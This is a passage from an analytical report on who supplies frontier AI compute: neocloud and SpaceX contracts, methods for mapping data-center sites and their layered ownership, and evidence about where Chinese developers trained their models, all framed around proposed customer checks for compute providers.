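CoreWeave's backlog, the revenue it expects from signed contracts, is a poor guide to what it can supply today. The backlog reached $132.5 billion at the end of September, up from $104 billion in June, as Dina reported in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (2026). CoreWeave would need nine years to earn that much at its third-quarter revenue of $3.66 billion. Its results release on Business Wire (2025) says the backlog includes its own estimates of future revenue, and that all of it depends on CoreWeave delivering the service. In November, CoreWeave raised its forecast for 2026 revenue but kept its forecast for the power it would have running by the end of the year at just over 1.85 gigawatts. Its managers said that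 prices had risen by about 25% in July and another 10% later in the quarter, so some of the growth in revenue came from charging more for the same chips.

The accounts give less detail about who the customers are. Sean (2026) reports in *Customer Concentration, Explained* that two customers provided 30% and 24% of CoreWeave's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A year earlier, one customer provided 67% and no other reached 10%. CoreWeave identifies these customers only by letter, and warns that it may reassign the letters from one period to the next. It has named some important customers elsewhere. One of its filings, excerpted in *Primary documents*, mentions OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta. Anthropic signed up in April 2026.

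Even without customers' names, the percentages limit how much any frontier developer could have bought. CoreWeave's largest customer paid it about $1.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's compute bill for that quarter was $9.86 billion, so Anthropic got at most 11% of its compute, by cost, directly from CoreWeave. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026, or $12.5 billion in an average quarter, so its limit is about 9%. If OpenAI and Anthropic were the two largest customers, CoreWeave's share of their combined spending would still have been about 9%.

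The share was probably smaller in 2025. Microsoft, CoreWeave's largest customer in 2024, was very likely the customer that provided 67% of revenue. If so, OpenAI paid CoreWeave less than $137 million in the third quarter of 2025. Epoch AI cites reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing that year, or about $4 billion a quarter, so CoreWeave's direct share was at most around 3%. By then, OpenAI had committed to pay CoreWeave up to about $22.4 billion over several years, according to CoreWeave (2025). Judging CoreWeave's role that year by the size of this commitment would greatly overestimate it.

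The most encouraging figure for customer checks in CoreWeave's accounts is that 98% of its revenue comes from customers who committed in advance. The other 2% was about $73 million in the third quarter of 2026. At an illustrative $2 per H100-hour, that would buy about 37 million chip-hours, roughly half of what a training run of 10^26 operations needs, so the customers without commitments could not have trained one such model that quarter even by combining their purchases. A check when the contract is signed would therefore cover almost every customer able to train a model of that size, although some of the commitments may be short.

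CoreWeave would find it harder than Amazon to enforce rules against a large customer. Its operating income in the quarter was $207 million, but its interest costs were $846 million, so losing a customer worth 30% of its revenue could threaten its ability to pay its lenders. Amazon would face a much less serious problem if it cut off Anthropic. CoreWeave also expected about $9 billion in customer prepayments over the following three months, and it might have to refund some of this if it stopped serving those customers.

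### When the customer is another cloud company

Nebius, a neocloud based in Amsterdam, sells mainly to hyperscalers. By June 2026 it had more than $45 billion of long-term agreements, including one with Meta for up to $27 billion over five years (S&P Global, 2026). Converge Digest's *Nebius Builds Momentum with $17–19B Microsoft Deal and $3B Meta Contract* (2025) reports two earlier deals, one with Microsoft for $17.4 billion to $19.4 billion and a smaller one with Meta. Nebius's largest customer provided 33% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Nebius is still much smaller than CoreWeave. It expected to have 220 megawatts connected at the end of 2025, according to Parameter's *Nebius NBIS stock $3 billion Meta contract offsets weak Q3 results* (2025), and 800 megawatts to a gigawatt a year later.

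When OpenAI rents from CoreWeave directly, OpenAI is the customer, and CoreWeave's checks work as the KYC proposals intend. When CoreWeave rents the same machines to Microsoft, which lets OpenAI use them, CoreWeave's customer is Microsoft, and OpenAI is Microsoft's customer. A rule that applied only to the company operating the machines would then produce an accurate but nearly useless report that Microsoft is renting a large number of chips.

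Requiring everyone who sells access to computing to check their customers would identify OpenAI, because Microsoft would have to check it. But CoreWeave and Microsoft might then both report the same chip-hours, CoreWeave under Microsoft's name and Microsoft under OpenAI's. A regulator adding up the reports would count those hours twice unless the reports also identified the machines. Egan and Heim propose that providers investigate anyone a customer sublets capacity to, which could prevent the double counting. CoreWeave would then have to ask Microsoft, a large customer and also a competitor, who Microsoft's customers are.

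Microsoft could also use the chips to train its own models. CoreWeave would then be the only outside company with records of the training, so its customer check would be more valuable than in the resale case. CoreWeave might not know which case applied, since the contract and billing could look the same.

CoreWeave's accounts give a rough upper limit on how much OpenAI computing took place this way. The customer that was probably Microsoft paid CoreWeave about $915 million in the third quarter of 2025. If Microsoft had passed all of that capacity on to OpenAI at cost, it would have accounted for nearly a quarter of OpenAI's average quarterly spending. The real share was probably much lower, because Microsoft has many other uses for chips. Even so, far more of OpenAI's work may have run on CoreWeave's machines than OpenAI's direct payments to CoreWeave suggest. Google, another hyperscaler,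 also buys from CoreWeave, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

The next table lists the main neocloud deals with a reported value. The figure for Lambda is the $86 billion that Anthropic has promised to Nscale and Lambda together, minus Nscale's share, which is assumed to be the $45 billion reported in the press.

| Seller | Buyer | Reported value | Who would use the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | OpenAI | Up to about $22.4 billion | OpenAI |
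| CoreWeave | Meta | Up to about $14.2 billion | Probably Meta |
| Nebius | Microsoft | $17.4–19.4 billion | Microsoft or its customers |
| Nebius | Meta | About $3 billion, then up to $27 billion | Probably Meta |
| Nscale | Anthropic | About $45 billion | Anthropic |
| Lambda | Anthropic | Up to about $41 billion | Anthropic |

Most of these contracts, by value, are directly with OpenAI or Anthropic. That is a change from 2025, when a single buyer, probably a hyperscaler, provided two-thirds of CoreWeave's revenue. Direct sales make the developer easier to identify if the law covers neoclouds.

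Nscale, a London company that launched in 2024, shows how easily a site can move from one kind of deal to the other. In August 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay it roughly $45 billion over six years for about 460 megawatts, according to Channel Insider's *Anthropic Inks $45B Cloud Computing Deal With Nscale Ahead of IPO* (2026). The capacity is in the first of three buildings at Nscale's Monarch campus in West Virginia. Microsoft had signed a letter of intent for the site but withdrew during the summer. If Microsoft had gone ahead, it would have been Nscale's customer, whoever used the chips.

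At the computing power per megawatt of GB200s, 460 megawatts would run about 560,000 H100-equivalents, nearly half of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025. The building will use Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips, which should do more work with the same power. But Nscale doesn't expect it to be running until late 2027, and a two-year-old company could easily be late with a project of this size, so the deal is evidence about where Anthropic may train models in 2028.

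Channel Insider also lists a $10 billion contract with Volta for a data center in Norway and a 20-year, $9.1 billion deal with Riot Platforms. AI chips are unlikely to stay useful for that long, so the Riot contract is probably mostly for buildings and power. Crusoe is also hard to classify, because it rents out chips through its cloud business but is also the developer of the Abilene campus, where Oracle operates the machines that OpenAI uses.

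### How much of the world's compute neoclouds own

Hyperscalers owned 71% of the AI chips that Epoch AI counted at the end of 2025. The other 29% was about 5.8 million H100-equivalents out of 20 million. Chinese companies had just over 5% of the total and SpaceX's AI business had about 3%, so neoclouds owned at most about 21%.

CoreWeave had about 850,000 H100-equivalents, and Nebius's 220 megawatts would run about 200,000 more if its mix of chips was similar to OpenAI's. Together they owned about 5% of the total, which is a lower limit for the neocloud share. The remaining 16%, or about 3.1 million H100-equivalents, belonged to smaller neoclouds, universities, governments and ordinary businesses. If smaller neoclouds owned at least half of that, as Epoch AI thinks they may have, the neocloud share was between 13% and 21%. Neoclouds don't sell all of their capacity directly to developers,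 and much of it is unrelated to frontier AI.

Whether a neocloud is large enough for a frontier run depends on how large a run has to be to count as frontier. A run of 10^26 operations in 90 days takes about 32,000 H100s, which draw 46 megawatts, or about 13,000 GB200s, which draw 27 megawatts. Nebius had room for several such runs at the end of 2025. If 50 owners had shared the remaining 3.1 million H100-equivalents equally, each could have completed such a run in about seven weeks, provided its chips were on one fast network. The real distribution is surely much less even, but quite a few little-known companies could probably host a run of this size.

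Far fewer could have hosted GPT-6 Astra. Its 100,000 GPUs would draw about 210 megawatts if they were GB200s. That is nearly all the power Nebius had connected at the end of 2025, and about an eighth of what CoreWeave was running across many sites in September 2026. Neoclouds also had little spare capacity. In August, CoreWeave's chief executive described its near-term capacity as "effectively sold out" (Gerut, *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity*, 2026). When Anthropic needed a very large block of Nvidia chips in the spring, it got them from a rival developer. IDC (2026), a market research firm, said Anthropic chose the rival over CoreWeave, Lambda and Nebius because the rival could offer a larger and more concentrated block of capacity.

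### SpaceX starts renting to its rivals

SpaceX acquired xAI and its Colossus data centers in February 2026. Musk said SpaceX didn't need all of their capacity. On May 6, SpaceX agreed to supply Anthropic with all of Colossus 1's capacity, more than 300 megawatts, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026). The site held about 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, equivalent to roughly 300,000 H100s.

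Two weeks later the companies enlarged the deal, and Anthropic said it would also start using GB200s at Colossus 2 in June (HotHardware, *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO*, 2026). SpaceX filed to go public the same day. According to the filing, as quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or nearly $45 billion in total, with a reduced fee in May and June. Either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. Anthropic's November filing lists commitments to SpaceX of up to $120.5 billion, so the arrangement seems to have grown considerably.

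Google also agreed in early June to pay $920 million a month for about 110,000 GPUs, according to Alderson (2026) in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*. Alderson suspects from the price that they are GB200s. Reflection, a much younger American AI developer, was to pay $150 million a month from July for newer GB300s at Colossus 2, as Saleem reported in *SpaceX Rented Out Colossus 1 Over Its ‘Mish-Mash’ Of GPUs* (2026). In about two months, SpaceX had agreed to supply three other developers from data centers built for its own models.

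SpaceX's AI revenue nearly tripled to $7.6 billion in the third quarter, overtaking revenue from Starlink, its satellite internet service (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). Anthropic's fee at the full rate was $3.75 billion of that, about half. If Google and Reflection had also paid in full for the whole quarter, only about $600 million would have been left for Grok, the coding tool Cursor and everything else. So at least one of them was probably not yet paying its full rate.

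The same $3.75 billion was 38% of Anthropic's compute bill for the quarter, so at most 62% can have gone to hyperscalers, and any payments to CoreWeave and other neoclouds would lower that share. This is the clearest sign that frontier developers no longer rely on hyperscalers for nearly all their rented compute. Hyperscalers probably supplied more than 62% of the computing itself, though, because Anthropic paid a premium for compute it bought on short notice. The SpaceX contract could account for three-quarters of the $5.0 billion that Anthropic spent under short-term commitments.

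It is less clear whether SpaceX hosts any of Anthropic's training. Anthropic's compute chief, Tom Brown, wrote in early May that the company would use Colossus for inference, according to Business Insider's *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026). He wrote this before the companies added Colossus 2 to the deal, and the accounts raise some doubt about whether inference is still the only use. Serving customers took 27% of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026. The same share of the third-quarter bill would be $2.7 billion, about $1 billion less than the SpaceX fee for the quarter. Either the share rose sharply, or some of the SpaceX chips did other work. Even if those chips did only inference, they would have freed chips at Amazon and Google for training.

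Suppliers' accounts and press releases seldom answer such questions. In describing its deal with Meta, for example, CoreWeave says only that it will power "next-generation workloads." Egan and Heim's threshold would cover Anthropic as a SpaceX customer either way, since Colossus 1 could perform 10^26 operations in about ten days at 40% of its peak speed.

Musk carried out a customer check of a sort before the deal. In a post reproduced in Neowin's *Anthropic taps SpaceX's Colossus Supercomputer to solve Claude compute crunch* (2026), he wrote that he had spent a lot of time with senior Anthropic staff to understand how they make sure Claude is good for humanity, and was impressed. Egan and Heim's checks would cover owners, directors and funding, and would have revealed very little about Anthropic that wasn't already public. Musk instead looked at what the customer was like, but he ran a competing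 AI company and stood to earn $15 billion a year if he approved the deal.

A formal check would be more useful in Reflection's case. If Reflection pays the same price per GPU as Google, $150 million a month buys about 18,000 GB300s, which could perform 10^26 operations in roughly two months. A regulator watching only the best-known developers might not expect Reflection to have that much capacity, but SpaceX's records would show it.

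Google's contract raises the resale problem again, this time with an AI developer as the potential reseller. Google could train Gemini on the SpaceX chips, use them to answer its own users' queries, or rent them to Google Cloud customers. SpaceX would record Google as the customer in each case.

SpaceX said in its filing that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2 while renting part of the site to others. Customer checks there would miss Grok, just as customer checks at Google would miss Gemini.

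A company can quickly switch between renting out its computing capacity and using it in-house. WIRED's *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year* (2026) quotes SpaceX as saying it expects to sign more contracts like Anthropic's, but SpaceX also says in the filing that it could take capacity back for its own projects. A list of compute providers from April 2026 would probably have left SpaceX out. By July SpaceX was one of the largest suppliers to frontier developers, and it could turn Colossus 1 back into a private cluster for training Grok on 90 days' notice.

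## What observation of data center sites shows about owners and tenants

Satellite images can show where a data center is, roughly when it opened and how many chips it could hold. They are a good check on what companies claim about their sites, because a campus that draws hundreds of megawatts is hard to hide. Working out who owns and uses a site takes other evidence. Colossus 1, for example, looks the same in an image whether SpaceX is training Grok there or renting the whole site to Anthropic.

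Epoch AI keeps the main public dataset of large AI data centers. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*, which republishes the data, showed 96 sites on November 18, 2026, of which 76 were at least partly running and 20 were under construction. By the end of the month, Epoch AI listed 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, which is the power available to computing equipment, excluding cooling and other building systems. Epoch AI estimates that the dataset covers 46% of the world's running AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

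### How researchers find a site and count its chips

The search for a data center usually starts with a news story, a company announcement or a social media post that gives only a county or a town. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, researchers then look through free, low-resolution satellite images for large areas of freshly cleared land, and buy sharper images of the likely spots. They found Amazon's campus in Madison County, Mississippi, this way, and recognized it because its buildings resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. Together, cooling units outside the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse.

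Permits add details that images can't show. A company that installs diesel generators normally needs an air quality permit, and its application may include the number and size of the generators, blueprints and the name of the facility's owner. Generator capacity is a rough guide to a site's peak power, though some of the largest sites have much less backup power than they would need at full load. Permits also describe plans, which can change. For example, OpenAI pulled out of an expansion at its Abilene site, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand*.

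Researchers can also estimate a data center's power from its cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity chips use turns into heat, so the cooling capacity limits how much power they can draw. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to model how cooling capacity depends on the number and size of the fans. Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each at a Google data center in Omaha, and its model gave a capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the site listed a cooling flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

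The model is less accurate when researchers misidentify the equipment. Its first estimate for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin was 1.5 gigawatts, because researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. The current estimate for the one building running there is 369 megawatts. Epoch AI says its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

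The last step is to divide IT power by the power each chip needs, as in the estimate of OpenAI's total. If nobody has disclosed the type of chip, Epoch AI infers it from what the owner was buying about three months earlier. Each of the eight buildings at Abilene has about 103 megawatts of IT power, enough for about 49,000 GB200s (roughly 125,000 H100-equivalents). This is close to the 50,000 chips that Epoch AI assumes for the first building.

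The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI's published method doesn't explain in detail how to analyze the images. Other researchers can therefore check Epoch's arithmetic more easily than its identification of equipment, such as chillers, in the images.

### What the images leave out

Even with a perfect analysis of a site, Epoch AI sometimes doesn't know who uses it or how much of it, because cloud companies and developers often keep these arrangements secret. It marks such users as "likely" or "speculative." For example, Epoch AI's *AWS Berwick* lists Anthropic as a possible user of an Amazon site in Pennsylvania, based on a newspaper report.

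It is also hard to tell from the outside what equipment some buildings contain. Amazon's standard design has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet a building can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips. At New Carlisle, Indiana, the main campus of Project Rainier, Epoch AI relies partly on a rule of thumb that a building starts running about five months after its roof is complete.

Company statements can correct such estimates, but they need careful reading. In October 2025 the head of Amazon Web Services (AWS) said that about 500,000 chips were running in Indiana. They were Trainium2 chips, which Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* counts as 300,000 H100-equivalents. His figure is easy to confuse with Epoch AI's estimate of about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, by which time four more buildings were running. By October 2026, the site had reached an estimated 818,000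 H100-equivalents.

Small sites are a more serious gap. Epoch AI acknowledges that it misses many data centers below 100 megawatts. A 90-day training run of 10^26 operations needs far less power than that, so it could take place at a site nobody is watching.

Images are more useful for dating the largest runs. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that two buildings with a total of about 100,000 GPUs were running there from late December 2025, and that the next two started around late May 2026. If OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra at Abilene on many more than 100,000 GPUs, it probably couldn't have started at that scale before May. This supports the reading that Sam Altman meant GPT-5.5 when he said in March that OpenAI was training a model there.

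### Four campuses, layer by layer

The table shows who holds each layer of four large sites. "Confirmed" means a company involved has said so publicly. "Reported" means the information comes from researchers or the press, and "inferred" means it follows from the other layers.

| Site | Land and buildings | Owner of the chips | Who runs the machines | Who uses them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Lancium's campus, with buildings that Crusoe leases to Oracle (reported) | Oracle (reported) | Oracle (confirmed) | OpenAI (confirmed) |
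| New Carlisle, Indiana (Project Rainier) | Amazon (inferred; it built the site) | Amazon (reported) | Amazon (confirmed) | Anthropic (confirmed) |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | QTS built it, with Microsoft as tenant (reported) | Microsoft (reported) | Microsoft (inferred) | OpenAI, Microsoft and others (reported) |
| Hyperion, Louisiana (not yet running) | Joint venture between Meta and outside investors (confirmed) | Meta (reported) | Meta (inferred) | Meta (reported) |

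Sources differ over which company operates the Abilene site. Baxtel's *OpenAI* says that Crusoe built the eight buildings and leases them to Oracle, which runs the capacity for OpenAI. Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene* lists Crusoe as developer and operator. Both can be right if Crusoe manages the power and cooling while Oracle runs the machines. But a law requiring the "data center operator" to check its customer could then apply to Crusoe, which would report Oracle as its customer.

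Project Rainier is a simpler case. AWS built the first seven buildings in New Carlisle, Indiana, in less than a year and filled them with chips dedicated to Anthropic's models, according to *AWS Activates Project Rainier Data Center Campus* (Converge Digest, 2025). But *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that the project covered three states and that most of its chips were doing inference.

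Fairwater Atlanta has several users. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* lists OpenAI and Microsoft as likely users. Herrera (2025) reported in *The Wall Street Journal* that OpenAI was one of Fairwater's largest customers, that Mistral and xAI would also use the Atlanta site, and that Microsoft would train its own models there. xAI's presence may only mean that Microsoft runs Grok there for Azure customers. Probably only Microsoft knows how much of the site each company uses and when.

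Fairwater also shows why a training run may not have a single location. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a dedicated network connecting the Atlanta site to its sister site in Wisconsin, about 700 miles away. Epoch AI counts them as two data centers, with 769,000 and 446,000 H100-equivalents, but a single run might use both. This wouldn't affect a customer check, since Microsoft supplies the computing at both sites and could add up each customer's use.

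Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* projects that Hyperion will have 4.1 million H100-equivalents in early 2028, more than any site has today. Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* describes Hyperion as Meta's largest AI training cluster and puts the campus's planned capacity at 5 gigawatts. So far, Epoch AI has found evidence for only about a third of that capacity.

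Meta will own the chips at Hyperion, but it rents the buildings from a joint venture it announced in October 2025 to develop and own the site. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital hold 80% of the venture, and Meta holds 20%. Goldman (2026), in *Meta’s Hyperion AI data center will sprawl to four times the size*, reported Meta's purchase of about 1,400 acres next to the original 2,250, so different parts of the land may have different owners.

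At both Hyperion and Abilene, an AI developer will use a whole campus whose buildings belong mostly or entirely to other companies. But Oracle runs the machines at Abilene, so a customer check there could cover OpenAI. At Hyperion, Meta rents only the buildings, and its landlord has no obvious way to measure what the chips are doing, so Hyperion counts as in-house capacity.

The five sites with the most compute in the dataset held about 4.85 million H100-equivalents at the end of November. Abilene and New Carlisle, which each serve a single outside developer, held 38% of that. Colossus 2 and Meta's Prometheus, which belong to developers, held 46%, although SpaceX rents out part of Colossus 2. Fairwater Atlanta held the other 16%. Rented and self-supplied capacity are therefore roughly equal, at least among the very largest sites.

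### A chain of four companies in Texas

The longest chain of companies at any of these sites is at Beacon Point, a campus that the former bitcoin miner Hut 8 is building in Nueces County, Texas. The Energy Mag's *Anthropic’s $35B Lambda Deal*, drawing on *The Wall Street Journal*, describes how the arrangement would work. Hut 8 leases the data center to Nvidia. Lambda, a neocloud in which Nvidia has invested, gets access to the building, buys chips from Nvidia and installs them. Anthropic pays Lambda $35 billion over six years for about 350 megawatts of computing.

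At the efficiency of GB200s, 350 megawatts would power about 420,000 H100-equivalents, more than a third of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Newer chips would probably raise that number. Hut 8 expects the first power to reach the site in early 2027, so the arrangement is not evidence of where Anthropic trained its current models.

| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Hut 8 is building the site and has leased it out | Hut 8's announcements | Confirmed |
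| The tenant is Nvidia | Press reports from unnamed people | Reported |
| Nvidia provides the building to Lambda | Press reports, which disagree about the lease | Reported |
| Lambda buys Nvidia's chips and runs them as a cloud | Press reports | Reported |
| Anthropic buys computing from Lambda | Press reports and an account of Anthropic's draft share filing | Well supported, but the location is only reported |

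Hut 8 (2026) describes the tenant only as a company with a high investment-grade credit rating, and it declined to name the tenant when Bloomberg's *Hut 8 to Lease Texas AI Data Center* (2026) covered the first lease in May. The *Financial Times* later identified the tenant as Nvidia, citing five people familiar with the arrangement. Hut 8 is building the site to Nvidia's reference design for large AI data centers, which is consistent with that report but is weak evidence for it, since other tenants with Nvidia chips could use the same design. None of the companies had commented publicly on the deal by early September, according to w.media's *Anthropic strikes US$ 35 billion cloud deal with Lambda* (2026).

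The disagreement over the lease matters for customer checks. The Next Web's *Anthropic has signed a $35bn cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda* (2026) reports that Lambda holds the lease and that Nvidia has a separate arrangement with Hut 8 to secure the capacity. If so, Hut 8 would contract directly with the company that runs the machines. If Nvidia holds the lease, Hut 8's check would identify Nvidia, Nvidia's would identify Lambda, and only Lambda's would identify Anthropic. If Lambda runs the machines itself, it would also be the only one of the three suppliers with a record of chip-hours.

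The chain of companies behind Hut 8's River Bend campus in Louisiana is nearly as long, but they have been more open, so the public can follow it from Hut 8 to Anthropic. Fluidstack leases 245 megawatts there, and Google guarantees the lease payments, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *Hut 8 Selects Southeast Louisiana*. Hut 8 names Anthropic as a partner in the project. Anthropic will use Fluidstack's clusters to train and run its models, according to 10/12 Industry Report's *Hut 8 lands a massive partnership for its West Feliciana data center*.

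### What a check adds when there is only one customer

An AI developer that is the only tenant of a data center campus is in much the same position as an owner. It usually pays for the capacity even when it leaves chips idle, and it may influence the layout, the network and the choice of chips. But in most of these arrangements, another company still controls access to the machines and can measure their use.

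There is a good case that an identity check at such a site is nearly pointless. Amazon already knew who Anthropic was before spending an estimated $39 billion on a campus for it. Lenders also do their own checks. Investors bought $4.25 billion of notes to finance the first phase of Beacon Point, and they are unlikely to have done so without good information about who would pay the rent.

The compute threshold also adds little, because Anthropic could pass 10^26 operations at New Carlisle within a week. A customer that has reserved a whole campus may also be charged for every chip and every hour, used or not, so later bills would show only that it was still renting the site. Epoch AI already publishes a similar estimate of the site's capacity.

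Records of actual use are more valuable than capacity figures. Epoch AI says that data centers typically draw 60% to 80% of their power capacity on average, so capacity overstates how much work they do, and it doesn't show what kind of work that is. In a year, New Carlisle could complete about a hundred training runs of 10^26 operations, or none if Anthropic used it only to answer users. Amazon may be able to distinguish training from answering users by how steadily the chips run and by the traffic between them. That traffic isn't visible in satellite images, and a landlord probably couldn't see it either.

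Identity checks also regain some value when the public doesn't know the tenant or the tenant changes. On December 1, 2026, Hut 8 (2026) announced an 18-year, $7.2 billion lease with "a Developer of Frontier AI Models" that it didn't name. Hut 8 knows who the developer is, but a regulator would have to ask. At Beacon Point, Anthropic's reported contract lasts six years and Nvidia's reported leases last 15, so another developer may be using the site in the 2030s. A rule that required a check only when the building was first leased would miss such a change.

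A supplier's ability to cut off access is harder to assess. Oracle could in principle lock OpenAI out of about a million H100-equivalents at Abilene, and OpenAI would struggle to replace them quickly. This gives Oracle far more leverage than a cloud company has over a customer who can move a small job elsewhere. But a cutoff would leave Oracle with a campus of idle chips and no other customer lined up to use them, so Oracle would probably act only under a clear legal order.

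Records and enforcement both depend on a company other than the tenant running the machines. A rule for landlords would cover Crusoe and Hut 8 but provide little information about training. A rule for the companies that run the machines would cover Oracle, Amazon and probably Lambda. If a tenant ran the machines itself, as Anthropic plans to do at some future sites, that second rule would no longer provide independent information about training.

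## What Chinese records show about owned, domestic and foreign capacity

Chinese developers often publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a finished model, but seldom say where they trained the models. US export controls give them a reason to keep quiet, because a developer that names its host may reveal that it uses chips American companies can't freely sell to China. The evidence about training locations comes from technical papers, share filings, university purchase records, accusations by US officials and press reports with unnamed sources.

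### What the weights reveal about the chips

Published weights can contain evidence of which chips a developer used. Before training starts, software fills a model with random numbers. A GPU divides this work among its processor cores, so the pattern of numbers depends on how many cores it has. Traces of the pattern survive training. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* describes recovering those traces and searching for the chips and settings that reproduce them. Among Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the B200 and B300 have 148 cores, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152.

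Six models from four Chinese companies matched Blackwell chips, which require a US license for export to China. The six models include DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3, which is from the Beijing start-up Moonshot. For Alibaba, Zhipu and Tencent, the newest models the method could read matched the older Hopper generation, which includes the H800, a chip Nvidia made for China. The method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had named their hardware.

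This is strong evidence about the chip that produced the starting numbers. The same chips probably did the training, but the method doesn't prove it. It also can't identify the owner or the country, since a GB300 in Thailand leaves the same pattern as one in Shanghai.

The training runs were fairly small by American standards. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developer's report on the series, gives the figures for an estimate. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens:

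6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 operations

This figure leaves out the later stages of training. It is about half the outside estimate for GPT-4 and a tenth of 10^26, yet DeepSeek says the model is only three to six months behind the leaders in reasoning. Unemployment Labs estimates that the run needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips for two to three months, and that Kimi K3 needed 2,000 to 3,000. These estimates are very uncertain (the range for K3 is 1,000 to 8,000), but the same calculation for the earlier DeepSeek-V3 gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek reported using.

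V4-Pro's chips would need about 5 megawatts if they drew as much power as GB200s. Nobody is likely to spot a cluster that size in satellite images.

China's limited chip supply doesn't show that such runs took place abroad. The chips used to train V4-Pro would be equivalent to about 5,600 H100s, while Chinese companies owned roughly a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That total excludes smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad. Epoch AI cites an estimate that more than 100,000 A100s and H100s entered China in 2024 despite export controls.

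The table gives the best evidence for eight developers. For some of them, the most recent model with useful evidence is not their newest.

| Developer | Recent model | Where it was trained | Who owned the chips | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro, April 2026 | Not known; GB200 or GB300 chips | Not known | Company report, analysis of weights |
| Alibaba | Newest readable Qwen models | Probably its own data centers; Hopper chips | Probably Alibaba | Technical papers, analysis of weights |
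| ByteDance | Doubao models | Not known | Not known | Technical papers, anonymous press accounts |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1-Pro, November 2026 | Perhaps Thailand; GB200 or GB300 chips | Not known | US official's claim, analysis of weights |
| Zhipu | Newest readable GLM models | Not known; Hopper chips | Probably its suppliers | Share prospectus, analysis of weights |
| MiniMax | M3, June 2026 | Not known; B200 or B300 chips | Probably its suppliers | Share prospectus, analysis of weights |
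| Tencent | Newest readable models | Not known; Hopper chips | Not known | Analysis of weights |
| Huawei | Pangu Ultra, April 2025 | Probably its own cluster; Huawei chips | Probably Huawei | Company report |

### DeepSeek's own cluster

DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund that was buying AI chips before ChatGPT existed. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes a cluster of 10,000 A100s that the company designed and deployed for training. The cluster uses a version of the A100 that fits into ordinary server slots. In tests, these chips ran at about 83% of the speed of those in Nvidia's DGX servers, but each server cost 60% as much. Compared with a cluster built from DGX servers, the company's cluster needed 122 network switches instead of 1,320 and cost about half as much.

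The paper also directly challenges Egan and Heim's premise that ownership is impractical for most AI companies. It argues that renting from a cloud for around two years can cost as much as buying a dedicated cluster. DeepSeek was a small company, but it had a steady need for chips and found ownership cheaper. At 40% of peak, its A100s could perform 10^25 operations in about three months.

The evidence of ownership gets weaker for later models. In its December 2024 report on V3, DeepSeek says it trained the model on 2,048 H800s in about 2.8 million chip-hours. It calculates a cost of $5.6 million by assuming a rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek uses that price only to convert hours into dollars, so it isn't evidence that the company rented the chips. The company's history makes ownership more likely.

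Even the history is of limited help in working out where DeepSeek trained V4. Nobody has reported a US license for DeepSeek to import Blackwell chips, so it may have used them abroad, rented them from someone else or acquired them in breach of the controls. *DeepSeek-V4* mentions testing one technique on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. The technique speeds up communication between chips, and the reported gains are mostly for running models, so the test is only weak evidence that DeepSeek trained V4 on Huawei hardware.

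DeepSeek seems to want more machines of its own. It plans a one-gigawatt campus at Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia, according to ServerNews' *DeepSeek построит собственный гигаваттный ИИ ЦОД во Внутренней Монголии* (2026). TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) reports that the campus would hold at least 160,000 Huawei chips, all for inference. Both articles rely on Bloomberg's unnamed sources, and the schedule depends on how many chips Huawei can make. The plan does not yet show where DeepSeek trains its models.

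### Alibaba and the other large companies

Like Google, Alibaba runs a large cloud business and develops its own models, called Qwen. An and colleagues note that Alibaba built its own network for training language models on H800s. In a 2024 paper on that network, Alibaba's engineers said that one section could connect about 15,000 GPUs. That many H800s, running at 40% of peak performance, could complete a training run the size of V4-Pro's in under three weeks.

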